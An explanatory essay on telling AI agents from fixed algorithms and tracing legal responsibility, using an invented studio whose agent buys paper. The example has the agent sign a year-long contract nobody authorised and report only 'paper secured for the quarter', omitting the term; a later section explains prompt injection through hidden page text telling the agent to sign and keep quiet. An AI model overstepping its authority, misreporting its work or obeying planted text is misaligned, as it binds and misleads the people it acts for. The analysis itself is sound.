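# Telling AI agents from fixed algorithms, and finding who answers for what they do

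## Software that acts for someone, and why the law looks for a person

People have let software act for them for decades. Machines sell parking tickets, insurers' systems issue policies, and trading programs buy and sell while their owners sleep. Much of this software consists of fixed algorithms, which follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. Given the same input and the same internal state, a fixed algorithm does the same thing each time. Companies now also sell AI agents. An AI agent is given an objective, then chooses and carries out steps towards it with tools such as a web browser or a payment service, changing course in response to what it observes. If one of those steps is later disputed, the person who set the objective may never have seen it, let alone chosen it.

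Most legal rules on contracts, payments, trading and harm depend on something a person did, such as giving an instruction, agreeing to a price, intending to deceive or failing to take care. With a fixed algorithm, one can usually find that person by asking who wrote the rule it followed, but an AI agent may act without such a rule.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, traces the technical difference to where the rules come from. For much of the twentieth century, AI developers encoded human expertise as symbols and rules that determined each output. Machine-learning models instead pick up patterns from data, and even their developers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output. Such models allow more autonomy, which is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out acts without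 a person deciding or approving them. A system may choose an act but need a person to carry it out. The Go program AlphaGo chose its own moves, including one that baffled expert observers before it proved effective, but a person had to put the stones on the board.

An AI agent does both. In the Law Commission's example, a person asks for a holiday, and the AI agent breaks the request into steps (a destination, flights, a hotel, a limited budget) and makes the bookings online, in a loop of planning, acting and checking.

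In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl distinguish AI agents from older software by the range of their possible responses. Web crawlers, older stock-trading systems and robot vacuums have a finite set of responses, even if it is too large for anyone to test in full. An AI agent built on a large language model can produce any sentence, so nobody can list its responses. But Desai and Riedl emphasize that this does not let the agent take any action, because it acts through other companies' software, which accepts only certain requests.

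### Two meanings of "agent"

In computer science, an "agent" is something that acts. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and its prior knowledge. A chess program qualifies, whether or not anyone has given it permission to do anything.

Lawyers also use the word "agent" for someone who acts for another with permission. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law that Desai and Riedl quote, one person, the principal, shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The agent's authorized acts can then change the principal's legal position. If a shop's buyer signs an order, for example, the shop owes the money. *Law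 at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can fill either role, since the law counts a company as a person.

The two meanings of "agent" overlap enough to mislead. Desai and Riedl imagine an office at three in the afternoon, with an urgent document that must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss gives an assistant the address and the deadline but doesn't say how to send it. The assistant chooses an overnight courier that charges $150, although two others would have charged $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive one. An AI agent could make the same booking from the same instruction. But the assistant, unlike the software, has agreed to take direction. She owes her employer loyalty and care, and she could lose her job and be sued if she took a kickback from the courier.

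Some legal scholars nevertheless want society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense". Desai and Riedl disagree. They use the law on legal agents as a catalogue of what can go wrong when one party acts for another, but they fear that talking about software as a person will end up shielding the people behind it. At least one company has tried to shield itself this way. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, and he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the submission remarkable and rejected it. A single small-claims ruling binds few people, but the case shows that companies can benefit when software is confused with a legal person.

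An AI agent can have a principal in the plain sense of a person or organisation it acts for. Calling someone the principal identifies who might be responsible for what the agent does, but does not settle whether the agent's acts bind them.

### The people around the system

Three other roles come up often. The developer is the company that builds the model or the AI agent (called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act). The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use in its own activity. The user gives the system its task. A consultant who uses an AI agent to book her own business travel is deployer, user and principal at once. In a large firm, the user may be a junior employee and the principal may be the firm.

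The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, divides the parties more finely. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, its July 2026 statement on AI harms separates data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and the third parties who suffer the harm. The separation matters because several of these people can shape a single act. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping AI agent whose developer has set it, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The user's request and the developer's instructions then both influence which product the agent chooses.

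### Why legal rules look for a person

A "person" in law need not be human. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Should AI be given legal personality?*, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that lets its holder own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Companies have it, as do a river in New Zealand and temples in India. No AI system does. The Law Commission raises the possibility as a "potentially radical option" but doubts that present systems are advanced enough to warrant it.

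Legal personality matters because many legal rules depend on someone who can consent, hold a state of mind, or receive notice. A contract rests on agreement, and only a person can agree in the sense that makes a promise enforceable. Rules against fraud, for instance, depend on what someone knew or intended. Consumer statutes require sellers to disclose terms on the assumption, according to The Regulatory Review, that a human buyer will understand them and exercise judgment before paying. An AI agent can process the text of a warning while the buyer it was meant to protect remains unaware of it.

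An injured party also needs a defendant with assets, and AI agents "cannot pay fines or damages, and they cannot appear in court", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. Even the rules that move liability from one party to another require a person at the start. An employer can be vicariously liable, meaning liable without personal fault, for an employee's wrong. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person who could have committed the wrong.

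Punishment is the hardest part of a person's legal role to transfer to software. Blycha and colleagues describe a process in which a person learns the law, acts, bears the consequences and behaves differently next time. A company has no body to imprison, but it acts through people, and its directors can lose their posts or their own money, so punishment can still change what it does. When an AI agent causes harm, the liability falls on somebody else after the event, and has not been shown to affect what the software does next. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a registration scheme for AI agents, so they have reason to make this difference look large. A developer can retrain a misbehaving model, and a deployer can cut off its access, but in each case a person makes the correction and responds to the threat of a penalty, which supports the law's search for a person.

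### Why a fixed algorithm fits

Courts have kept looking for a person behind machines that follow a fixed algorithm. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. On this analysis, a contract can form without the machine having a mind. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had quoted for and issued without referring back to them. They were bound even while unaware of the policies, because they had set the criteria and invited brokers to use the software.

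The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) built on both cases in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made with one another. The court reasoned that a deterministic program can generally do only what its programmer set it to do, and gives the same output each time for the same input. A judge who needs to know what a party knew can therefore trace the output back to what the programmer knew. The court also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned later, up to when the contract was made.

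Nobody in these cases knew of the particular deal as it happened, but somebody had set the conditions for it. Setting those conditions is giving an instruction in advance, much like a standing order to a bank. This is true whether or not the rules are wise. The trades in *Quoine* went through at prices far from the market's, and the court could still identify whose rules had produced them.

A person sets an AI agent's objective, but the conditions for any particular act may not exist until the software generates them. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that once an organisation removes people from the decisive step, it becomes unclear who exercised judgment, who had authority and who is accountable.

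Lawyers disagree about how much this disturbs existing law. The Taskforce concluded, according to Freshfields (2026), that English law can generally deal with AI harms without a wholly new regime. Blycha and colleagues report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was less confident in its November 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It warned that the relevant doctrines developed around human decisions, and that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business that deployed it. Companies list risks very broadly in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that courts will struggle. But the Taskforce's conclusion does not cover when an agent's actions are binding, because its statement, as Whittaker notes, expressly excludes the formation of contracts by AI.

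### An invented example: three ways to buy paper

Imagine a design studio that uses 40 reams of paper a week and could hand the buying to any of three systems.

System A is a fixed algorithm. Whenever stock is below 80 reams and the price is at most $6 a ream, it orders 160 reams from one supplier. System B is the same script, except that the price arrives by email and a language model reads it. Programmers call this a workflow. The programmer fixed the sequence of steps, and the model carries out one of them. It can't choose the next step or look for another supplier, but if it misreads the price, the script could order or hold off by mistake.

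System C is an AI agent with web access and the power to accept suppliers' terms. Someone at the studio tells it, "Keep us in paper for the 13-week quarter for under $3,000." That person is the user, and the studio is both deployer and principal.

The quarter requires 520 reams of paper. At the supplier's price of $5.50 a ream, they would cost $2,860, well within the budget. The price then rises to $6.50, which would bring the total to $3,380.

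Systems A and B stop ordering. This is a nuisance, because the studio has less than two weeks' paper left once stock falls below 80 reams, but anyone who opens the script will find the $6 limit and can ask who put it there. System C instead finds a 12-month subscription at $2,600 a quarter and signs. That is $400 under budget, but the terms commit the studio to $10,400 over the year. The studio had neither told System C to sign a year's contract nor forbidden it. The deal may turn out well if the studio keeps using paper at the same rate, but if the studio closes after the first quarter, it faces $7,800 in charges for paper it will never use.

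Whoever has to sort out that bill must first ask what kind of system placed the order, because the answer determines whether to look for a rule and its author or for an objective and a record of the steps the system took. The product's label will not settle the question, since a seller may well call System B an "agent" too.

The next question is whose act the signature was. Blycha and colleagues list six things the law must be able to settle for every act of an AI agent. Four of them bear on this question: for whom the agent acted, with what authority, whether that person had the legal capacity to do such a thing, and what rights and obligations followed.

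The question of who bears the loss has to wait until then, because the loss can fall on someone other than the person whose act it was. The studio might owe the supplier the full amount but have a claim against the developer of System C. Or there might be no contract, and the supplier would be left with the paper.

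## How an AI agent turns an objective into a series of actions

The design studio's System C started with a one-sentence objective and ended up signing a one-year contract. It did this by repeating a short cycle in which a language model takes in text and produces text.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. It can't open a web page or pay for anything on its own, so ordinary software around it carries out those actions. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators and companies define these systems, argues that this surrounding software creates agency. It attributes no agency to a very advanced model that only writes text, but a great deal to a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can change a database.

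One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The surrounding software assembles a text. It contains the deployer's standing instructions (programmers call them the system prompt), the user's objective and a description of each available tool.
2. The model processes the text and produces a next step. This may be a message to the user or a tool call, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as a response that triggers a tool to run. A tool call names the tool and fills in the details, such as the words to search for.
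3. The software runs the tool, if the permissions allow it.
4. The result comes back as text, and the software adds it to everything that came before.
5. The model processes the longer text and produces another step, which may continue the earlier plan or abandon it.

The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of calling a tool, or when the software stops it, for instance after a set number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers, recommends such limits and also describes agents that pause for human input at checkpoints or when they get stuck.

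The plan is only more text, and the system isn't bound to follow it. Writing "compare suppliers, then order" makes those steps more likely, but a surprising search result can still lead the agent to do something else. This flexibility lets an AI agent get past a broken link or a sold-out product without anyone having written a rule for either, but it also means that an agent asked to order paper can end up signing up for a subscription.

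The tools also affect the outcome. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that after the model moved to a different folder, it made mistakes with file locations written relative to the current folder. They kept the objective the same but changed the tool to accept only full locations, and the mistakes stopped.

### Memory, subgoals and other AI agents

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may exceed that limit. The software then drops or summarises older material, or saves notes and retrieves them when they seem relevant. The AI agent's memory is whatever text the software gives back to the model. If a user's first message includes "nothing beyond this quarter" and a summary two hours later omits those words, the later steps will not reflect the instruction, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

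The model also splits an objective into subgoals. "Keep us in paper" might become "find out weekly use", "get current prices" and "place an order". Each subgoal works as a new instruction that no person wrote.

An AI agent may give some subgoals to other AI agents. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers arrangement, a central model breaks up the task, delegates the parts to other models and combines their results. This suits tasks whose parts nobody can predict, such as a software change that may affect two files or twenty. But a worker has only the text it receives. If System C asked a second AI agent for "the cheapest source of 520 reams", the instructions would omit the quarter and the $3,000.

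Such delegation is now routine at OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its own researchers work, the company counted both the AI agents that a researcher starts and the "subagents" that those agents start. By October, more than two thirds of its researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four of these running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Each handover adds a step that lawyers may later have to consider when dividing liability.

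### What separates an AI agent from a workflow

A fixed algorithm such as System A has no such loop of planning and revising. It can handle only situations that its designers considered beforehand, as Lassiter and Bent note of purely rule-based designs.

Workflows are harder to classify because they contain a language model. Anthropic distinguishes them from agents by what determines the next step. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent quote this alongside OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

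OpenAI's wording describes what the customer gets. By that wording, System B would count as an agent because it buys paper without help, and System A arguably would too. Anthropic's wording describes how the system works, which makes it more useful for finding out whose choice an act was. If a workflow does something wrong, the fault lies in the sequence a programmer wrote or in a step the programmer gave to a model. An AI agent may have no written sequence to inspect.

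A common workflow sorts customer messages. The model labels each one as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question, and code sends it to the matching procedure. A wrong label can mean that a customer misses out on a refund, but all the paths a message can take are set in advance.

Real products aren't always purely workflows or purely agents. Anthropic classes orchestrator-workers as a workflow, even though the central model decides what the subtasks are. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a note on the developer site Hugging Face, points out that OpenAI's toolkit lets programmers either script the order of steps or leave it to the model, and that many systems do both. A refund service might follow a script up to the payment and then let a model choose the amount. So it makes more sense to classify the particular act in dispute than the whole product, and any formal test of agency has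 to account for such mixtures.

### From the price rise to the subscription

Here is one plausible way System C could have gone from "Keep us in paper for the 13-week quarter for under $3,000" to a 12-month contract. The right-hand column lists what System C added to what the user said.

| Round | What System C did | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up past orders and multiplied 40 reams a week by 13 weeks, giving 520 | The studio will go on using paper at the same rate |
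| 2 | Checked the usual supplier, found a price of $6.50 and worked out a total of $3,380 | $3,000 is a firm ceiling, and going over it is a problem to solve without telling anyone |
| 3 | Searched for other suppliers | The studio is happy to change supplier, and would like that better than buying fewer reams |
| 4 | Found a 12-month subscription at $2,600 a quarter and ranked it first | "Under $3,000" means this quarter's bill, so the other $7,800 doesn't count |
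| 5 | Accepted the terms | Power to accept suppliers' terms extends to a year's commitment, and nobody needs to confirm it |
| 6 | Reported "Paper secured for the quarter at $2,600" and stopped | The length of the contract isn't worth mentioning |

None of these assumptions is absurd. A human assistant would make the first without noticing, and the studio would be irritated to be asked about it. The fourth and fifth cause the damage, even though they are consistent with the wording of the request.

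In any round, the model could have asked the user a question instead of calling a tool. Whether it does depends on its training and the deployer's standing instructions. The Rundown AI reports a case, from Anthropic's own account, in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If System C had asked a similar question before round 5, a person would have seen the contract. But that person would have been asked to approve only the last step, and might never have learned that System C had considered a smaller order and passed it over.

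The studio could ask System C afterwards why it signed. The answer would be more generated text, and the reason in it might be plausible but have played no part in the choice.

### Why the objective leaves so much open

An objective is underspecified when the user would reject some of the outcomes that satisfy its wording. Nearly every request in ordinary language is underspecified. The studio could rule out the subscription by adding "no contracts longer than the quarter", but System C could still buy paper too thin for the studio's printers, or have all 520 reams delivered on one morning to an office with no storage room. People who know each other fill such gaps from shared experience, though even they sometimes get it wrong.

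Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues, also from 2026, in which people hesitated to issue a prompt because they couldn't tell how much the AI agent might do in response. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that the purposes of an agentic system may be "too wide". Osmond and Jego object that this misplaces the blame. They argue that a system's purpose can be too wide only if its programming makes it so, because its standing instructions and tools strictly bind it. If it reads personal data it doesn't need, a developer failed to restrict its access.

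They are right about the tools, because a payment tool that rejects charges above $500 will do so whatever the model writes. Standing instructions are a weaker control, since the model usually follows them but sometimes doesn't. If the system prompt says "Ask before signing anything", the model will probably ask, but a signing tool that won't run without a person's click makes approval mandatory. Even a hard limit can fail to prevent an unwanted purchase. A $3,000 cap on each payment would still have let System C take out the subscription, because the first charge is $2,600.

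Osmond and Jego also call an AI agent's intermediate steps inherently unforeseeable to the developer, which seems too strong. Nobody could have predicted this particular subscription, but anyone who lets software accept suppliers' terms can predict that it will someday accept bad ones.

### Why the same request can lead to different acts

An agent can act differently each time it is given the same objective, partly because of sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. If a task involves five choices and the model makes its usual choice 80% of the time at each, the chance that it makes all five usual choices is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. About two runs in three will therefore depart from the usual path somewhere. Most departures won't matter (a differently worded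 search, say), but one could lead the agent to sign something instead of asking first.

The context varies as well. The deployer may have edited the standing instructions last week, or the software may have retrieved a note from an earlier job. Tool results change from hour to hour as suppliers alter prices and pages fail to load. Since each step builds on the text of earlier steps, a small early difference can affect the final result.

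Programmers can make an AI agent's sampling less random and replay saved web pages to it. Under those conditions, the agent might do the same thing every time, but it still wouldn't be a fixed algorithm, because no one would have written the rule that led from a price rise to a subscription. Repeating an act in the laboratory shows that the system can be made predictable, but not that a person chose the act.

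Entering the request again proves little in an investigation of a disputed purchase, because the second run may end with a question to the user even if the first ended with a signature. The investigator needs a record of the text that went into the model in the original run, including the tool results.

### Who gave the instruction

That record would contain words from several people, and from other software:

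- The developer trains the model, which gives it habits before anyone sets it a task, and may put instructions of its own into the product.
- The deployer writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools, permissions and limits.
- The user states the objective and may change it midway.
- Authors of web pages, emails and documents contribute whatever the AI agent reads. Some have no idea that software will read their work, and others are counting on it.
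- Other AI agents send requests, results and offers. They may be workers on the same task or may belong to a seller.

A deployer can also change what the developer built. Osmond and Jego give the example of a deployer that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then turned the original developer's text-producing model into a system that acts.

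All this material reaches the model as one long text. Markers show who each part came from, and developers train models to give priority to the deployer and the user and to treat web pages as information. Training makes this behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model has no separate channel reserved for genuine instructions. If a web page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The sentence can be hidden from human visitors, for example as white text on a white background.

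If the stationery seller had hidden a line on its page telling purchasing software to take the annual plan and not to bother the customer with the length of the contract, rounds 4 to 6 of System C's route could look exactly as they do in the table. There would then be only partial answers to who instructed System C to sign for a year. The seller asked for the year, but the studio, which had asked only for paper, gave System C a tool that could accept terms, and the developer supplied a model that failed to disregard the seller. Nobody who had only the signed contract could tell whether it resulted from the planted instruction or from an unlucky reading of "under $3,000".

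Planting an instruction can be hard to distinguish from advertising. A visible banner reading "Best value: annual plan" also reaches the model as text and may influence its choice. Most people would call the banner fair and the hidden instruction a trick, but the model processes both in the same way, so people have to distinguish them by judging what the seller was doing.

Hidden text can do less to the other two systems because they don't have the loop. It has no effect on System A, which reads a single number from a fixed place. System B is more exposed, because a model reads the supplier's email. A planted line could lead the model to report a price of $5.50 when the supplier is charging $9, and the script would then order 160 reams for $1,440 when it should have waited. But no email can make System B sign up for a subscription, because its programmer never wrote that step.

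### How much AI agents finish without help

The longer an AI agent runs before a person checks its work, the more of these gaps it fills alone. Companies that build AI agents have begun to publish figures on this, mostly about their own research staff. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, estimates that in October its AI agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

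Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that 79% with a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference (running finished models). An average across such different jobs is a poor guide to how well agents do any one of them.

People also stepped in more often than the word "agent" might suggest. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Those interventions can help identify who is responsible, because each time somebody saw the work and steered it. Anthropic's figures show human involvement less clearly. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" means that Claude completed most of a task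 from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Two days after OpenAI's November report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measure of "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a 50% time horizon as the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

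Much of the gap between a week on METR's tasks and 46% on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks comes from the kind of work involved. Software can check many of METR's tasks automatically, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or have no clear finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when the scoring considers the work as a whole. The new update includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

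The gap widens if the user wants the AI agent to succeed four times out of five. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that an extrapolation from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Critics have told him that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, which would lower the internal figure, so 12 minutes is probably too low. None of these figures covers purchasing, but 12 minutes is more than enough time for a person to sign up for a paper subscription.

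## Testing whether a system is an agent and how much it decides alone

Sellers can call almost any software an agent, and researchers offer little to correct them. Lassiter and Bent found that the word may describe a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, or one that adapts over time. Someone who has to judge a disputed act can manage without a definition that covers every case, by working through four steps:

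1. Check that the system keeps acting on something it also observes.
2. Change what its acts achieve, and see whether its way of choosing changes.
3. Write down what counts as the system, its goal and a change.
4. Grade how much it decides alone, using its permissions, settings and logs.

### Step 1: Look for a loop between acting and observing

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to distinguish agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on that environment over time. The agent has its own agenda, and its actions affect what it later senses. A designer can build in this agenda as a goal, so the software needs no wishes of its own.

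A payroll program fails the test for being an agent. It reads the hours people worked and pays them, but the payments don't normally affect what it reads next. It also stops after each run until someone starts it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, though Franklin and Graesser think one that corrects mistakes as the user types might pass.

A thermostat passes Franklin and Graesser's test for an agent because it runs continuously and the heating it switches on changes the temperature it senses next. They accept this result and admit that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further requirements.

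The definition is too broad for assigning responsibility. The design studio's System A meets it because the system reads the stock level and orders paper, and the delivery raises the stock level it reads next. Systems B and C meet it too. The definition therefore puts a script with a $6 price limit in the same class as software that signed a year's contract on its own. If an office overheats because somebody set the thermostat to 30 degrees, calling the thermostat an agent doesn't help identify who set it.

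Franklin and Graesser list extra properties that define narrower classes of agents. One is flexibility, meaning that the system's actions don't follow a script. An investigator needs a property like this and a way to test for it.

### Step 2: Change what the act achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on cause and effect, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets prices to make a profit passes the test, because it would probably choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. The paper also describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would be the same rock if the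 pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, the value of each choice is the chance of reaching the cheese:

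- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. The values swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned of the change goes left.

In a second experiment, the experimenter puts the cheese back but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the side it didn't choose three times in four. Choosing right now gives the mouse a 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, so it should choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that always heads for where the cheese usually is would pass the first experiment but fail this one.

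Moving the cheese tests whether a mouse is an agent only if the mouse can find out about the move. In Kenton and colleagues' account, it can learn this from repeated trials. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, a mouse that takes its usual route has not failed the test.

The same method can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter feeds it equally well wherever it ends up. A mouse that only wanted cheese should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects how well it is fed. If it still adjusts, it must want to be in a particular square for some other reason.

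#### Thermostats and frozen policies

If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt. It still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not.

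They reach the same result for most policies that software learns by trial and error. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the policy stops adapting once training ends. It therefore generally passes the test only when considered together with its training process.

Counting the design process helps an investigator find who made a choice. If the designers alone would have responded to a change, the choice was theirs or that of whoever later adjusted the settings. The Singapore court reasoned similarly when it traced a deterministic trading program's output to its programmer.

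#### Does a language model with fixed weights pass?

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while customers use the model. On a strict reading, the model is therefore another frozen policy, and an AI agent built on it fails the test unless we count the model's training.

This reading is too strict because it would also exclude the mouse, which a determined observer could describe as one fixed mechanism that turns a lifetime of experience into a next step. The test is only useful if learning from experience counts as a change of policy. A model's behavior can change in this way while its weights stay the same, because its input includes everything the surrounding software has given it during the task. For example, after a tool result shows that orders are arriving short, the model can respond differently to the same price and stock level. Applying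 the test to an AI agent therefore means looking at how it behaves over the course of a task.

An AI agent can therefore pass the test by adapting within a task, but that adaptation is easily lost. If the next job starts without the notes from the last one, the system may order from the same bad supplier again. The same system could fail in the first minute of a job and pass in the third hour, so the tester should give it the notes, tools and instructions it had when it carried out the disputed act.

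#### Half of every order goes missing

Suppose the studio's supplier starts delivering half of each order and charging for all of it, at the old price of $5.50 a ream.

System A still orders 160 reams at a time, but only 80 arrive. They last two weeks instead of four, so the same rule makes System A order twice as often, which might look like adaptation. Each order costs $880, or $11 per ream delivered, and the quarter's 520 reams would cost $5,720. The $6 limit never stops the orders because it applies to the listed price. A programmer who had known about the short deliveries would have written a different rule, so the programmer is the person to find.

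System B has the same ordering rule and fails in the same way. However, if the supplier's email mentions the half deliveries, the model that reads it might report the price as $11, and the script would stop ordering. The reading step would then have adapted, even though the ordering rule couldn't. In a dispute about the reported price, the tester should examine the reading step separately.

System C can compare the delivery note with the order. It might then order double, demand a refund, change supplier or ask somebody what to do. If it reliably responds to short deliveries in any of these ways, and nobody wrote a rule for them, it passes the test.

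"Reliably" matters because an AI agent's behaviour can vary from run to run even when the deliveries don't. A tester could run the task 20 times with full deliveries and 20 times with half deliveries. If System C changed supplier once in the first set and 17 times in the second, chance would be a poor explanation. If it ordered as usual every time, the tester would have to check whether any of its tools showed what had arrived. Franklin and Graesser make the related point that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light.

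A fixed algorithm can also pass a test that uses only one change. A programmer could add a line to System A that increases each order in proportion to what was missing from the last. System A would then handle half deliveries correctly, but it would keep ordering if the supplier began sending envelopes instead of what was ordered. The tester should try several changes, including some that the programmers are unlikely to have considered, and check whether the code contains a rule for each one.

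#### Scoring the pursuit of a goal

The mouse test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal also gives that move a probability of 80%. Its accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting each side with a probability of 50% gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that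 moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

This could help to expose a hidden goal. For the shopping AI agent whose developer takes a share of some retailers' revenue, a tester could check whether "maximise the developer's share" predicts the agent's purchases better than "find the user the best deal". But the score depends only on what a system does, not on what produced the behaviour. A one-line script that always moves towards the cheese also scores 0.69. A high score is therefore a reason to think that somebody or something selected the behaviour for its result, but it doesn't show whether a programmer did so in advance.

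### Step 3: Fix the frame before seeing the result

Some researchers doubt that any such test can find a fact about the system itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer has to make four choices before deciding whether something is an agent: where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and think different frames can give different answers about the same system.

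With a loose enough definition of a goal, one could say that a broken thermostat always set to 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Adaptation also depends on the definition. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any variation in output counts, but not if the observer looks only at the rule. People disagree in this way about whether language models with fixed weights are adaptive.

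Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which variables the model includes. If the investigator omits a real decision from the diagram, the method instead labels the things it directly influenced as decisions. This would be a serious hazard in a legal dispute, because a company could try to shift blame to its software by leaving its own decisions out of the diagram. For example, if the studio leaves out the manager who chose the $6 limit, the limit may appear to be a decision that System A made.

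*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar criticism of attempts to measure goals. It concludes that such a measure can show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of the paper's weaker arguments is that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of looking for cheese as any other. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is zero in that case, which is a sensible way to record a lack of evidence.

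Adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Scoring AI agents that bargain with one another would involve the same problem.

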